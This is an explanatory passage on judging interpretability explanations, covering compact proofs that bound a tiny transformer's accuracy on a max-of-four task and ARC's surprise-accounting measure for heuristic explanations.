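Researchers can also assess an explanation of a whole network, without listing its circuits, by using it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but understanding how it works makes many of those runs unnecessary. If the explanation is incomplete, the proof is still valid but guarantees a lower accuracy, because it must allow for the unexplained parts causing as many mistakes as possible. Causal scrubbing, by contrast, gives those parts values from other inputs.

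Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP block, and about 8,300 weights. The researchers found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

They wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

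| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million possible lists. The cubic proof uses the way the network's output splits into separate paths. If the model is right on a set of related lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original list. Checking only these simpler lists takes about four million times less computation and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The difference in computation grows with the length of the list. Adding a fifth number would multiply the computation by about 80 for the brute-force proof, but only by about 1.6 for the cubic proof.

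The sub-cubic proofs use the full explanation and reduce computation by another factor of 16, but their guarantees are much weaker. One reason is that they have to use the worst case for different parts of the model separately. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rival is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. When y is 1, the first term is 10 and the second is −9 or −10. When y is 2, the first is 0 and the second is 1 or 0. The lead is never below 0. But taking the lowest value of each term separately gives a useless bound of 0 − 10 = −10.

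The averaging trick relies on the second term depending mostly on y. That term's average is −9.5 when y is 1 and 0.5 when y is 2. Adding these averages to the first term gives 0.5 in both cases. The second term never falls more than 0.5 below its average for a given y, so the bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is exact. To use this trick, researchers need to know which terms vary with which inputs, and they get this from the explanation of the model. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

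Gross and colleagues found partial support for the hope that a better explanation gives both a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation but had looser bounds, because the explanation simplifies what the model does. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

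They also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 output scores on each list. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof 2¹³. But 2¹³ is 8,192, nearly the number of weights in the network, so this count is better for ranking proofs than for estimating the share of a network that people understand.

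The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models is that small errors add up. If 100 components each add an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

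Their models also lacked MLP blocks and normalisation, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later works on compact proofs and recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Applying it to a language model would also require stating precisely what to prove, such as a limit on the model's average loss over a defined distribution of text.

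### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, wants to avoid these worst-case assumptions. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which are mathematical arguments that don't have to meet the standard of a proof. They can assume that unexplained errors behave typically, which allows the errors to cancel.

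Without a proof, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Surprise accounting measures their quality in bits:

total surprise = bits needed to state the explanation + surprise that remains once one accepts it

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin flip has a surprise of 1 bit. A good explanation is short and makes the model's behaviour unsurprising, so the total of its length and the surprise is low.

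ARC's worked example is a small logic circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 of its possible inputs. Without an explanation, one might treat each output as a coin flip, which gives 256 bits of surprise. Listing all the outputs removes that surprise but takes 256 bits to write down, so the total is still 256 bits. An explanation based on how the gates fit together takes 23 bits and implies that the output is always TRUE. After counting those 23 bits, one could say that the explanation removes 91% of the original surprise.

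That percentage depends on how one counts the bits. ARC counted 1 bit for specifying whether a gate was AND or OR, because it considered only those two types. Choosing among all 16 possible two-input gates would take 4 bits. ARC's researchers acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary and is an obstacle to a formal definition. For a real network, one would need a similar convention for counting the bits needed to describe its weights, and two reasonable conventions could give different coverage figures for the same explanation.

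An explanation can cover inputs that nobody sampled. Suppose someone tested only some of the logic circuit's inputs and concluded that the output was TRUE at least 99% of the time. The best explanation would probably be the same 23-bit one, which implies that the output is TRUE on every input. ARC hopes to use explanations this way to estimate the probability of dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in a random sample. It has also considered other objectives for this purpose.

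The results so far are for very small systems. Besides the logic circuit, ARC shared a draft explanation of the model that finds the largest number in a list. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as methods that can certifiably predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does. Even if ARC achieves this, explaining why a language model is accurate would also require facts about the world, such as which athletes play basketball. There may be no way to explain these facts that is much shorter than listing them.
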